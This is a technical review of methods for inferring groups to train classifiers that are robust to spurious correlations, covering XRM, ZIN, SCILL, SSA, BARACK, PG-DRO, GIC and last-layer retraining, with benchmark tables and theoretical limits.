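### How XRM assigns examples to groups

XRM has six steps:

1. Assign each training example at random to one of two networks, the twins. Each twin trains only on its own half of the data.
2. At every training step, record what each twin predicts for the other half, which it has not trained on.
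3. Where such a held-out prediction differs from the label, replace the label with the predicted class, with a probability that grows with the twin's confidence.
4. Continue training each twin on its own half with the changed labels until the labels settle.
5. Compare both twins' predictions with the original labels. Put an example in the "mistake" environment if either twin gets it wrong, and in the other environment if both get it right.
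6. Combine the environment with the class label. This gives two groups per class.

If there are $c$ classes and the held-out twin gives its predicted class the probability $p$, the label flips with probability

$$\frac{c}{c-1}\left(p - \frac{1}{c}\right).$$

With two classes, this is $2p - 1$. A prediction with 50% probability never flips a label, and one with 90% probability flips it four times out of five. The twins' final layers start at zero, so every class initially gets the same probability and no labels flip until the twins begin to learn.

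Suppose twin A trains on a photograph of a landbird on water. Twin B has not trained on this image but has learned to associate water with waterbirds, so it predicts "waterbird" with 90% confidence. The label will probably change to "waterbird", which gives twin A one more example that pairs water with the label "waterbird". Twin A's predictions flip labels in twin B's half of the data in the same way. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an echo chamber.

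Even low-confidence mistakes can flip a label if they persist. A wrong held-out prediction with 60% confidence flips the label with probability 20% at each step, so the chance of at least one flip in ten steps is 89%.

In the team's ablation tests, both parts of the design were needed. Without held-out predictions, a network could memorize the rare examples and make few mistakes on them. Without flipping, the twins would be ordinary ERM models, which classify more than half of the rarest Waterbirds group correctly, so that group would be spread over both environments.

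Pezeshki and colleagues also used the number of flips to choose the twins' settings. They ran XRM with ten random combinations, discarded any for which the twins misclassified every example of one class, and kept the one with the most flipped labels at the end of training. On Waterbirds, nearly all the flips occurred in the two groups where bird and background disagree, and combinations with more flips tended to give higher worst-group accuracy after group DRO. The combination with the most flips led to a worst-group accuracy of 87.3%, and quite different settings did almost as well. One XRM run on Waterbirds takes about ten minutes, similar to ERM.

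The fifth step needs the original labels, but the short program printed with the paper overwrites the training labels as it flips them, then compares the twins' predictions with the overwritten ones. A flipped label will usually match those predictions, so the example will no longer count as a mistake. Anyone who adapts the program should keep a copy of the original labels for this comparison.

A test on artificial images shows that the twins rely almost exclusively on the shortcut. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a coat or a dress in its bottom half. The task is to recognize the clothing, but the digit matches the label in 99% of training images. When Pezeshki and colleagues blanked out the digit, an ERM model's outputs still varied somewhat with the clothing, but an XRM twin's outputs hardly varied at all. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% with XRM's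 groups and 85.3% with the true groups, compared with 50.7% for ERM.

XRM treats a confident held-out mistake by the twins as a sign that the example belongs to a rare group, but the label could also be wrong. CrossSplit, a method for training on noisy labels, also uses two networks on separate halves of the data, and it treats such mistakes as signs of wrong labels. Because XRM does not distinguish the two causes, it puts mislabelled examples alongside the rare groups, as JTT and EIIL do. Choosing the settings with the most flips does not separate the two kinds of example.

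### XRM's groups against human annotations

Pezeshki and colleagues compared three sources of groups on seven datasets: class labels alone, human annotations and XRM. In each case, they used the same source for training and for choosing settings on the validation set. The table shows mean worst-group accuracy over ten runs. In the rows for averages, the recovered shares are calculated from those averages.

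| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO, class labels | Group DRO, human groups | Group DRO, XRM groups | Recovered share, XRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4% | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% | 108% |
| CelebA | 54.3% | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% | 102% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% | 76% |
| CivilComments | 67.2% | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% | 76% |
| ColorMNIST | 10.0% | 9.9% | 10.1% | 69.7% | – |
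| MetaShift | 64.2% | 72.5% | 80.3% | 77.5% | 83% |
| ImageNetBG | 78.4% | 78.3% | 78.2% | 78.2% | – |
| Average of the first four | 63.9% | 67.7% | 80.5% | 80.4% | 99% |
| Average of all seven | 58.3% | 61.6% | 70.1% | 78.1% | – |
| Average without ColorMNIST | 66.4% | 70.3% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 96% |

On the four usual benchmarks, XRM's groups are as good as human-labeled ones on average. They do slightly better on the two image datasets and slightly worse on the two text datasets, although the difference on MultiNLI is well within the variation between runs. The largest loss is 2.8 points on MetaShift, which has only 3,499 images. On ImageNetBG, which tests whether models rely on image backgrounds, no source of groups helps.

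On average over all seven datasets, XRM's groups are eight points better than human ones, but this lead comes entirely from ColorMNIST, the coloured digits from the IRM experiments. Without that dataset, human groups lead by about half a point.

The "human" groups of ColorMNIST also differ in kind, because they record which of the two training environments an image comes from, whereas the annotation in Waterbirds records each image's background. Colour predicts the label better than shape in both environments, so Group DRO, which maximises accuracy on the worst training group, learns to rely on colour. It then fails on the test set, where colour usually predicts the wrong label.

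XRM separates images whose colour agrees with the label from those whose colour does not. With two colours and two classes, this is the same as dividing each class by colour, which is how the other datasets define their true groups. The 60-point gap shows that environments designed for IRM are unsuitable for group DRO. It does not show that XRM finds better groups than a person who annotates the spurious attribute.

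XRM did nearly as well as human annotation on most of a second set of benchmarks, whose test images come from an environment absent from training. PACS, for example, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. The second stage used CORAL, which makes a network's features similarly distributed in all training environments. Accuracy on the hardest test environment was 72.6% with ERM, 77.7% with human-annotated environments, 77.3% with XRM's environments and 71.6% with random ones.

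The environments XRM found in PACS matched the human ones only for some classes. When photographs were the test environment, XRM put 97% of the painted houses in one environment and all of the sketched houses in the other, but it put all the dogs in a single environment. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes and six environments, XRM raised average accuracy from 31.7% to 35.9%, while human environments raised it to 42.0%. XRM always produces two environments, which may be too few for such varied data.

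### The same groups with reweighting and subsampling

XRM's groups do less well with the two simpler methods for training on groups.

| Dataset | Group DRO: human / XRM | Reweighting: human / XRM | Subsampling: human / XRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.5% / 88.1% | 87.3% / 82.0% | 87.1% / 77.7% |
| CelebA | 88.3% / 89.1% | 82.6% / 81.1% | 83.9% / 81.1% |
| MultiNLI | 73.4% / 72.1% | 71.3% / 70.2% | 52.4% / 72.0% |
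| CivilComments | 73.8% / 72.2% | 73.4% / 72.2% | 71.1% / 44.6% |

On Waterbirds, XRM's groups score 1.6 points higher than human-labeled groups with group DRO, but 5.3 points lower with reweighting and 9.4 points lower with subsampling. On CivilComments, subsampling with XRM's groups reaches only 44.6%, far below the 65.4% from balancing the classes alone. MultiNLI seems to be an exception, but the result with human-labeled groups there has a standard deviation of 25.8 points, so some runs must have failed badly.

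Pezeshki and colleagues do not explain the drop on CivilComments, but subsampling may have contributed to it. After subsampling, half of the examples in each class are ones that at least one twin got wrong, so the feature the twins rely on barely helps predict the label. This is the intended effect if the feature is an image's background. But the easiest clue to a toxic comment may be an offensive word, which is a legitimate reason to call the comment toxic. If the twins learned such words, subsampling removed much of the evidence that a good classifier needs.

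Reweighting gives the groups the same proportions without this collapse, plausibly because it discards no data and a large network can fit all the training examples whatever their weights. The small amount of data left after subsampling may also have contributed to the collapse.

Subsampling is a good first choice for true group labels, but these results do not support it for inferred ones. A developer who has only XRM's groups should start with group DRO.

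### Two tasks with the same data

XRM works on Waterbirds because the background is the spurious attribute and the bird is the right feature. The people who built the dataset made that decision, and it is not recorded in the images or labels. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan et al., 2022) shows that no algorithm can recover such a decision from inputs and labels alone.

Their example uses digits that have one of two shapes and one of two colours. Suppose the training data contain these combinations:

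| Which features agree with the label | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Overall, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time. Two different processes produce exactly these proportions.

In the first, shape determines the label, with an error rate of 25%. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, so a reliable classifier must use shape. In the second, colour determines the label, with an error rate of 15%. Shape agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, so a reliable classifier must use colour.

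With environment labels, one can tell the processes apart by checking which feature's agreement with the label changes between environments. Once the environments are pooled, the two datasets are identical, so an algorithm that receives only the pooled data must treat them the same way and will do badly on at least one. More data would not help, because the proportions are the same for any number of images.

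This applies beyond the one example. Lin and colleagues prove that for any data with a spurious feature related to the label, another process with a different set of invariant features could have produced the same data. They define invariant features as the direct causes of the label.

They also trained several methods on both tasks. In the test set, the unreliable feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

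| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, shape is reliable | Test accuracy, colour is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM, reliable feature only | – | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL succeeds on the first task and fails on the second, and ERM does the opposite. Only IRM, which receives the environment labels, does well on both.

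### What XRM assumes

Pezeshki and colleagues ran XRM, followed by group DRO, on the same two tasks. They added a second pair in which shape agrees with the label more often than colour does. The two tasks in each pair have identical pooled training data.

| Reliable feature | Agreement in training: shape / colour | ERM | XRM | Best possible with the reliable feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% / 85% | 37% | 71% | 75% |
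| Colour | 75% / 85% | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| Shape | 85% / 75% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Colour | 85% / 75% | 75% | 40% | 75% |

In the first pair, XRM gains 34 points over ERM when shape is reliable and loses 28 when colour is. If both cases were equally likely, XRM would average 64% and ERM 61%. In the second pair, XRM gains 15 points and loses 35, so it would be the better choice only if a developer were more than 70% sure that shape is the reliable feature.

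XRM helps whenever shape is reliable, regardless of which feature agrees with the label more often. Colour is easier for a network to learn, and XRM steers the final classifier away from what the twins learn most easily. It therefore assumes that the easily learned feature is the spurious one. JTT, Learning from Failure and EIIL make similar assumptions.

The assumption is reasonable for Waterbirds, where a background of water or forest is easier to recognize than the kind of bird. It would be wrong for a classifier that sorts ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, because colour is both the easiest feature to learn and the right one. The "mistake" environment would then contain badly lit photographs, unusual varieties and wrong labels, and training on these groups would push the classifier away from colour.

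Someone therefore has to look at the two environments before training on them. Pezeshki and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with no group labels. The planes the twins classified correctly were mostly against blue sky and the deer mostly in green landscapes, while the misclassified ones were less typical. A person can recognize from such examples that the twins relied on the background, and can also supply the information that the pooled data lack, which is that the background should not matter.

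True group labels provide the same information. An annotator who marks the background of every bird has already decided that the background is spurious. Even a small validation set labelled this way can show that a model relies on the wrong feature.

### Auxiliary information

Lin and colleagues' method, also called ZIN, gets the missing information from a variable recorded with each example, such as the time or place at which someone took a photograph. ZIN learns a function $\rho$ that assigns examples to $K$ environments using only this auxiliary variable, $Z$. At the same time, it trains features $\Phi$ and a classifier $\omega$ on them:

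$$\min_{\omega, \Phi} \; \max_{\rho, \, \omega_1, \ldots, \omega_K} \; R(\omega, \Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ R_k(\omega, \Phi) - R_k(\omega_k, \Phi) \right].$$

$R$ is the average loss on all the data, $R_k$ is the loss on environment $k$, and $\omega_k$ is a classifier fitted to that environment alone. If $\omega_k$ does better than the shared classifier, the features relate to the label differently in that environment, and the penalty is positive. The search for $\rho$ aims for the largest penalty, as in EIIL, but it can only form environments that $Z$ makes possible.

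This works if $Z$ meets two conditions:

- **Invariant features stay invariant.** Once the invariant features $X_v$ are known, no division based on $Z$ gives further information about the label: $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$, where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about $Y$.
- **Spurious features vary.** For every spurious feature, some division based on $Z$ changes its relationship with the label.

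Lin and colleagues prove, under some further assumptions, that ZIN selects exactly the invariant features if both of these conditions hold, and that it fails if either is missing. EIIL's search violates the first condition because it can assign each training example to a group separately. It can therefore group examples by label, and no feature is invariant across such a split.

A simulation with two features shows how much a suitable $Z$ can help. The invariant feature agrees with the label in 90% of examples. The spurious one agrees in 99.9% of examples in the first half of the period and 70% in the second half. The methods were tested in four environments with different levels of agreement, and accuracy in the worst of these was 57.3% for ERM and 16.8% for EIIL. ZIN, which used the time of each example as $Z$, reached 85.4%, almost the same as IRM with the true environments (85.5%).

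Results on real data are less clear. On a version of CelebA where the task is to recognize smiling and gender is the spurious attribute, ERM's worst test accuracy was 47.6%. ZIN scored the same with one other facial attribute as $Z$, 63.5% with four, and 67.3% with seven. IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%. One of the seven attributes is "high cheekbones", which probably violates the first condition, since smiling raises the cheeks.

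A developer cannot check the first condition from the data without knowing the invariant features, so choosing $Z$ requires some knowledge of how the data arose. Lin and colleagues advise against variables that directly affect the label or result from it. In an experiment on classifying land cover from satellite data, models were trained on other continents and tested on Africa. Accuracy there was 58.3% for ERM, 62.5% for ZIN with climate variables and 66.1% for ZIN with latitude and longitude. Climate carries information about land cover, which is a likely reason it worked less well.

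Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, found that the same impossibility holds for graphs, such as molecules, and tried to get around it without an auxiliary variable. They assume that every spurious part of a graph changes its relationship with the label between training environments, and that the spurious and invariant parts are never equally strongly related to the label. Their method, GALA, looks for what is shared between graphs that an assistant model classifies correctly and graphs of the same class that it misclassifies.

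GALA outperformed ERM on artificial graphs whether the spurious or the invariant part was the stronger predictor. When the spurious part agreed with the label 90% of the time and the invariant part 70%, ERM reached 42.7% accuracy and GALA 72.5%. When the spurious part agreed 60% of the time and the invariant part 80%, ERM reached 77.3% and GALA 84.3%.

However, the two assumptions alone do not seem to rule out Lin and colleagues' example, although the GALA paper claims they do. In both digit tasks, colour agrees with the label more often than shape does in each environment. Both tasks meet the assumptions, but their pooled data are identical. GALA's proof also requires that the assistant model's correct and incorrect predictions separate the spurious parts, and that the size of the invariant part is known. These extra requirements probably make it possible to tell the two parts apart.

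### When there are two shortcuts

Inference can also fail when the easily learned feature really is spurious. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions that inferred groups must meet for a model that is invariant across them to ignore all spurious features.

The first condition, falsity exposure, requires that no spurious feature, or combination of them, predict the label equally well in every group. If one does, the model can use it without breaking invariance. The second condition, label balance, requires the classes to have the same proportions in every group.

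A split into correct and incorrect predictions meets both conditions on the usual coloured digits, which have one shortcut. But suppose every image also has a patch in one of two positions. Colour agrees with the label on 90% of images and the patch on 80%, and the two are independent within each class. A model that relies on these shortcuts will follow colour whenever they disagree, because colour is right more often, so its mistakes will be exactly the images whose colour disagrees with the label.

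The patch agrees with the label in 80% of the images in each inferred group. It looks invariant across the split, so the final model stops using colour but still relies on the patch.

XRM combines its environments with class labels, which balances the labels if the second stage gives the groups equal weight, but this does not remove the second shortcut, the patch. If the twins rely on colour, the patch matches the label 80% of the time in each of the four groups. Shape matches it only 75% of the time, because a quarter of the labels are wrong, so using the patch would still lower the loss under group DRO.

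Chen and colleagues propose SCILL, a different way of forming groups. It sorts the examples by the reference model's output and keeps splitting them until that output no longer predicts the label within a group. It then reweights the examples so that every group has the same class proportions. The next table compares SCILL with EIIL, using the IRM penalty for both. The first dataset has digits with colour and patch shortcuts. The second is HANS, a test set for models trained on MultiNLI. In HANS, sentences with the same words often have different meanings.

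| Method | Digits with two shortcuts | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.6% | 64.9% |
| EIIL | 51.0% | 65.4% |
| SCILL | 67.5% | 69.8% |

These are test accuracies. The settings were chosen on data like the training data, using the inferred groups for EIIL and SCILL. A classifier that used only shape could reach 75% on the digits. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the settings on data from the test distribution, EIIL reached 63.6% on the digits, still four points below SCILL.

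Label balance within the inferred groups also matters. On MultiNLI, the ratio of one class to another was 2.87 in EIIL's first group and 0.17 in its second. Reweighting to correct this imbalance did not by itself improve EIIL on HANS, but SCILL lost most of its advantage without it.

### Environment diversity and sample size

Environments can expose a spurious feature and still differ too little for a learner to detect it in a dataset of realistic size. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem for a linear model with Gaussian noise and known environments. They define the environments' diversity, $\gamma$, by how much the spurious features' averages differ between environments when the invariant features are the same.

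If the spurious features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, no amount of data can identify the invariant features in this model. Otherwise, the number of examples needed in each environment is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}| \, \gamma^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the data, $k$ is the number of invariant dimensions and $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. Halving the diversity quadruples the number of examples needed. Doubling the number of environments halves the examples needed in each one, but the total stays the same. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

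In simulations with 20 features, Zhou and colleagues measured the share of truly invariant features that a method selected. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased this share from 20% to 100%. In a separate comparison, using ten times as many examples increased it from 70% to 100%.

Their experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA provide less evidence about the effect of diversity, because the "high diversity" versions also have a weaker overall link between the spurious attribute and the label, which makes the task easier for any method. On Waterbirds, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 74% to 86%, but ERM, which ignores the environments, gained even more, from 68% to 84%.

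Even with enough data and diversity, the problem may be impractical to solve. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which an exhaustive search finds the invariant feature from a moderate number of examples, but any fast algorithm that did so would also solve a problem they assume to be computationally hard. This is a worst-case result and depends on that assumption. They also describe several kinds of structure in the data that make fast methods work.

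The formula also requires the environments to differ in every spurious direction. Guaranteeing this in general requires at least $d - k + 1$ environments, which is 17 when 4 of 20 features are invariant. Fewer can be enough if the spurious variation has a simple structure. XRM and EIIL produce two environments, which can expose only one direction of difference in this model. This fits the colour and patch example, where a single split exposed only one of the shortcuts.

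Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring the diversity of the environments before blaming a training method for poor results. Their measure is based on how much each learned feature's correlation with the label changes between environments. On inferred environments, though, a high value would not show that the changing features are spurious. Splitting the data by whether the first model predicted correctly sharply changes this correlation for any feature that model relied on, including the colour of a tomato.

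## What a small set of true group labels adds

Developers need true group labels in a validation set to choose the settings for Just Train Twice and several similar methods. They can also use those labels to train a model that predicts the group of every other training example, or to refit the last layer of a trained network. A second dataset in which the groups occur in different proportions can partly replace the labels.

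### Guessing the missing labels

Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, used the validation labels to train a network that predicts the spurious attribute, such as the background of a bird photograph. Their method, SSA, has five steps:

1. Split the group-labelled set in half. One half trains the attribute predictor, and the other half serves to choose its settings.
2. Split the training set, which has no group labels, into three parts.
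3. Train the predictor on the labelled half and on two of the three parts. In those two parts, the predictor's own confident guesses serve as labels.
4. Guess the attribute for the third part. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every part has guesses from a predictor that did not train on it.
5. Combine each guess with the class label to form groups, and run group DRO on them. The whole labelled set then serves to choose the classifier's settings.

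Step 3 is the difficult one. Let $\hat p(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the predictor gives to attribute value $a$, and let $\hat a$ be the most likely value. An example with class $y$ but no attribute label adds the loss $-\log \hat p(\hat a \mid x)$ only if $\hat p(\hat a \mid x)$ exceeds a threshold. The predictor becomes confident about large groups first, so those groups dominate its training if all groups share a single threshold. On CelebA, with 5% of the validation labels, about 105,000 images passed a fixed threshold, and only 712 of them counted as blond men.

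SSA therefore gives each group its own threshold. It uses 0.95 for the smallest group and sets the others so that every group contributes about the same number of examples. With these thresholds, training used about 2,400 images, 30% of them counted as blond men. The predictor's accuracy on blond men rose from 67.8% to 75.7%.

The table shows worst-group accuracy. JTT and SSA use the same validation labels, but JTT uses them only for tuning. The ERM and JTT figures come from Liu and colleagues' experiments, so the recovered shares are approximate.

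| Dataset | ERM | JTT | SSA | SSA, 5% of the labels | Group DRO | Recovered share, SSA: all / 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 89.0% | 87.1% | 89.2% | 99% / 87% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 89.8% | 86.7% | 88.5% | 103% / 96% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 76.6% | 76.5% | 76.6% | 100% / 99% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 69.5% | 69.1% | 107% / 103% |

SSA matches group DRO on all four datasets, within the variation between runs. Its lead over JTT is largest on CelebA (8.7 points) and MultiNLI (4.0 points), where JTT's error set contained very few examples of the worst group. CivilComments is not a very informative test, because balancing the two classes already achieves most of the gain there.

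The 5% column corresponds to 993 labelled images on CelebA and 4,123 labelled sentence pairs on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, a tenth of the validation set was enough for 88.9%, with the predictor trained on 58 labelled images, six of them waterbirds on land. Waterbirds is a somewhat easy test, because waterbirds on land make up a much larger share of the validation set than of the training set. A random sample of 58 training images would contain, on average, fewer than one. CelebA is a fairer test, since blond men are as rare in its labelled sample as in the training data. With 5% of the labels, the predictor trained on four images of blond men.

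SSA is slow. On Waterbirds, training its three predictors took nine hours on one graphics processor, compared with 2.3 hours for group DRO. On CelebA, training them took six hours, half as long as group DRO.

*BARACK* (Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) tests a simpler version of the same idea. It trains its group predictor only on the labelled examples and uses the class label to rule out impossible groups. Without this second step, the final worst-group accuracy often fell by 10 points or more. The next table shows results with 32 labelled examples per group for training and another 32 for validation. The task in U-CIFAR10 is to sort small photographs into animals and vehicles. Its groups are the ten original classes, and only 5% of the aeroplanes remain.

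| Dataset | Accuracy of group guesses, worst group | ERM | BARACK | Group DRO | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.5% | 60.6% | 89.6% | 90.9% | 96% |
| CelebA | 85.9% | 39.7% | 83.8% | 89.3% | 89% |
| U-MNIST | 87.7% | 93.4% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 67% |
| U-CIFAR10 | 67.9% | 88.4% | 94.5% | 97.0% | 71% |

Collecting 32 labels per group can require labelling thousands of images. If images are drawn at random from the training set, it takes about 2,700 Waterbirds images to find 32 waterbirds on land, and about 3,800 CelebA images to find 32 blond men. Those 32 waterbirds are also more than half of their group, leaving only 24 for the predictor to identify.

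The group-labelled examples alone are not enough to train the classifier. Group DRO trained on just those examples had lower average and worst-group accuracy than BARACK. The examples are useful for assigning groups to the much larger unlabelled set.

### What wrong guesses do to training

A group predictor with a low error rate can still fill a rare group mostly with examples that don't belong in it. Suppose the predictor gets the background wrong for 10% of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set. The guessed group "waterbirds on land" then contains 50 of the 56 true members and 106 birds that are really on water, so about two thirds of the group is wrong.

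A theorem in the BARACK paper reflects this. Let $r$ be an upper limit on the predictor's error rate in every group, $q$ the share of the rarest group and $n$ the number of training examples. With high probability, the final model's worst-group loss exceeds the lowest possible one by at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{r}{q} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{qn}}\right).$$

The damage is proportional to the error rate times $1/q$, which is about 86 for Waterbirds. At $r = 0.1$, the first term is above 8, which is too large to be informative. In practice, wrong guesses harm training much less than this term suggests.

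One reason is that the bound allows for the worst possible errors, such as a predictor that misplaces exactly the images the classifier finds hardest. Errors unrelated to difficulty only dilute the group. Group DRO could still use GEORGE's clusters on Waterbirds, even though they were more diluted than the guessed group in this example. Sohoni and colleagues prove that if the errors are unrelated to difficulty, the upper bound on the worst-group loss is never much worse than ERM's.

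The BARACK paper also tests whether the method's errors behave like random ones. For comparison, it runs group DRO on true group labels, with some flipped at random to match the predictor's error rates for each pair of groups. In most settings, worst-group accuracy was about the same as with BARACK's guesses. On U-MNIST with few labels, BARACK's errors lowered worst-group accuracy more than the random flips did.

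Guessed group labels sometimes don't need to be very accurate, as an experiment on U-CIFAR10 shows. With eight labelled examples per group, the group predictor was right on 42.9% of its worst group, and the final classifier reached 90.4%. Training the predictor on unlabelled images as well, much as SSA does, raised the predictor's figure to 83.7% and the classifier's to 94.0%.

SSA's CelebA results also support this. Its reported error rates with 5% of the labels imply that the guessed group of blond men would contain about 1,050 men and 1,670 women, a precision of 39%. Group DRO still reached 86.7%, compared with only 53.7% using GEORGE's clusters, the closest of which had a precision of 14%.

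### Soft guesses

Group DRO normally places each example in one group, even if the predictor is unsure. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, point out that some Waterbirds backgrounds show both land and water. Their method, PG-DRO, lets an example count towards several groups. If $p_i(g)$ is the predicted probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$, PG-DRO minimizes

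$$\max_g \left\{ \frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(g)\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}} \right\}, \qquad \tilde n_g = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(g).$$

The second term is the adjustment for group size from the original group DRO experiments. A waterbird whose background is land with probability 0.6 adds 0.6 of its loss to the group of waterbirds on land and 0.4 to the group of waterbirds on water. If every probability is 0 or 1, the objective is the same as in ordinary group DRO.

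Ghosal and Li compared hard and soft groups with several kinds of predictor. Supervised predictors train only on group-labelled examples, and semi-supervised ones also train on their own guesses. The zero-shot predictor uses no group-labelled examples.

| Predictor | Labels used | Waterbirds: hard / soft | CelebA: hard / soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Whole validation set | 88.0% / 91.0% | 88.6% / 90.0% |
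| Supervised | 5% of it | 87.5% / 89.2% | 87.5% / 89.4% |
| Semi-supervised | Whole validation set | 89.0% / 91.0% | 89.8% / 89.8% |
| Semi-supervised | 5% of it | 87.1% / 89.2% | 86.7% / 87.8% |
| Zero-shot | None | 87.6% / 89.4% | 87.8% / 88.8% |

Soft groups are never worse, and their mean gain is 1.6 points. The semi-supervised figures for hard groups are identical to SSA's published results, so those two rows may also reflect other differences in training. The supervised rows are better evidence, with gains of 1.4 to 3.0 points. In preliminary tests with GEORGE, by contrast, soft clusters did worse than hard ones. A likely reason for the difference is that a predictor trained on true labels is uncertain mainly about ambiguous images, while a cluster's boundary may be unrelated to the true groups.

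On the text datasets, PG-DRO reached 78.9% on MultiNLI, compared with 77.5% for group DRO with true labels, and 73.6% on CivilComments, compared with 69.1%. Only the CivilComments difference is clearly larger than the variation between runs, and on that dataset group DRO trains on coarse groups that do not match the test groups.

Guessing group labels may be unacceptable when the attribute is sensitive, such as race or gender, so Lokhande and colleagues avoid it. Their method, Worst-off DRO, considers every assignment of the unlabelled examples to groups that agrees with the known labels and the groups' estimated proportions, and trains against the assignment with the highest worst-group loss. If the true assignment is among those considered, the training objective is an upper bound on that of group DRO with true labels, but the bound is loose. According to Sohoni and colleagues, the method's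 worst-group accuracy is better than ERM's but substantially lower than that of methods that guess the labels.

### Comparing two datasets

A spurious attribute can also be identified when its relationship to the label differs between datasets. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, use this to infer groups without group labels. Their method, GIC, needs a comparison dataset whose group proportions differ at least slightly from those of the training set.

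GIC trains a classifier on a network's features to output a guess $\hat a$ of the spurious attribute. The classifier's parameters maximize

$$I(y; \hat a) + \gamma \, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y \mid \hat a) \,\|\, P_{\text{comp}}(y \mid \hat a)\big).$$

The first term is the mutual information between the label and the guess in the training set, which is high if the guess predicts the label well. In practice, GIC replaces it with a cross-entropy loss that is easier to estimate. The second term, weighted by $\gamma$, measures how much the relation between guess and label changes from one dataset to the other.

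On Waterbirds, a guess based on either the bird or the background would score well on the first term. In the training set, 85% of images with a water background show a waterbird. In the validation set, each class is split evenly between the backgrounds, so that share falls to the overall share of waterbirds. A guess based on the background therefore scores well on the second term, while one based on the bird's own features scores close to zero because those features indicate the same class in both sets.

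Han and Zou report that GIC recovers the true groups with higher precision and recall than earlier inference methods on several datasets, and that it gives higher worst-group accuracy with group DRO and three other ways of training on the groups. Mixup, which blends pairs of training examples, gave the best results, which nearly matched those with true group labels. Some of GIC's errors seemed to help Mixup, because they grouped similar-looking images that the annotation separates.

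The comparison data need no group labels and, in one version of GIC, no class labels either. Han and Zou suggest a validation set, unlabelled test data, or a non-uniform resample of the training set. Lin and colleagues proved that inputs and labels from a single pool lack evidence of which feature's relation to the label changes. Data collected elsewhere can supply that evidence. A resample of the training set is less safe because it cannot. Any difference from the original comes from how the developer drew the resample, so GIC then depends on an assumption built into the sampling.

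### Retraining only the last layer

SSA, PG-DRO and BARACK all train a second full network. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps the first one and fits only a new final layer $h$ to its features $\Phi(x)$, using held-out data with true group labels. In the form that Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, use, it minimizes

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{g} \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i = g} \ell\big(h(\Phi(x_i)), y_i\big) + \gamma \lVert h \rVert_2^2,$$

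where $|\mathcal G|$ is the number of groups, $n_g$ is the number of held-out examples in group $g$ and $\gamma$ sets the penalty on large weights. This is reweighting by group, restricted to one layer.

It works if ERM has learned the right feature but given the wrong one too much weight. Suppose a network has two features: $b$, which is +1 if the bird looks like a waterbird and −1 otherwise, and $c$, which does the same for the background. Suppose also that $b$ matches the label 90% of the time and $c$ 95% of the time, independently within each class, and that the classes are equally common. The best linear score is then

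$$\log\tfrac{0.90}{0.10}\, b + \log\tfrac{0.95}{0.05}\, c \approx 2.2\,b + 2.9\,c.$$

When the two features disagree, the classifier follows the background, so it gets every waterbird on land wrong. In group-balanced data, the features are the same, but $c$ matches the label only half the time, so its weight becomes $\log 1 = 0$. The score is then $2.2\,b$, which is right 90% of the time in every group.

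The last layer also has few parameters to fit. In the ResNet-50 networks common on these benchmarks, it has 2,048 weights and one constant for each output, so a modest validation set can be enough to train it.

Wang and colleagues list published worst-group accuracies for DFR of 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 70.1% on CivilComments. Each is within 1.5 points of the accuracy of group DRO trained with true group labels for the whole training set. These results come from different teams' experiments, but they suggest that most of ERM's failure on these datasets comes from its last layer.

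Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) also refits the last layer, but it gives more weight to examples that the first model predicts badly, as JTT does, and uses true group labels only for tuning. Its published figures are 90.4%, 82.0% and 68.7%. AFR scores 6.3 points below DFR on CelebA and less than three points below it on each of the other two datasets. The first model's errors on CelebA are mostly blond women, so weighting by error is a poor substitute for weighting by group there.

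### Inferred groups after the repair

If refitting the last layer removes most of the failure, inferring groups for the training set may no longer be worth the effort. ProME makes it possible to check this because it infers two environments while training the network and then refits the last layer with DFR.

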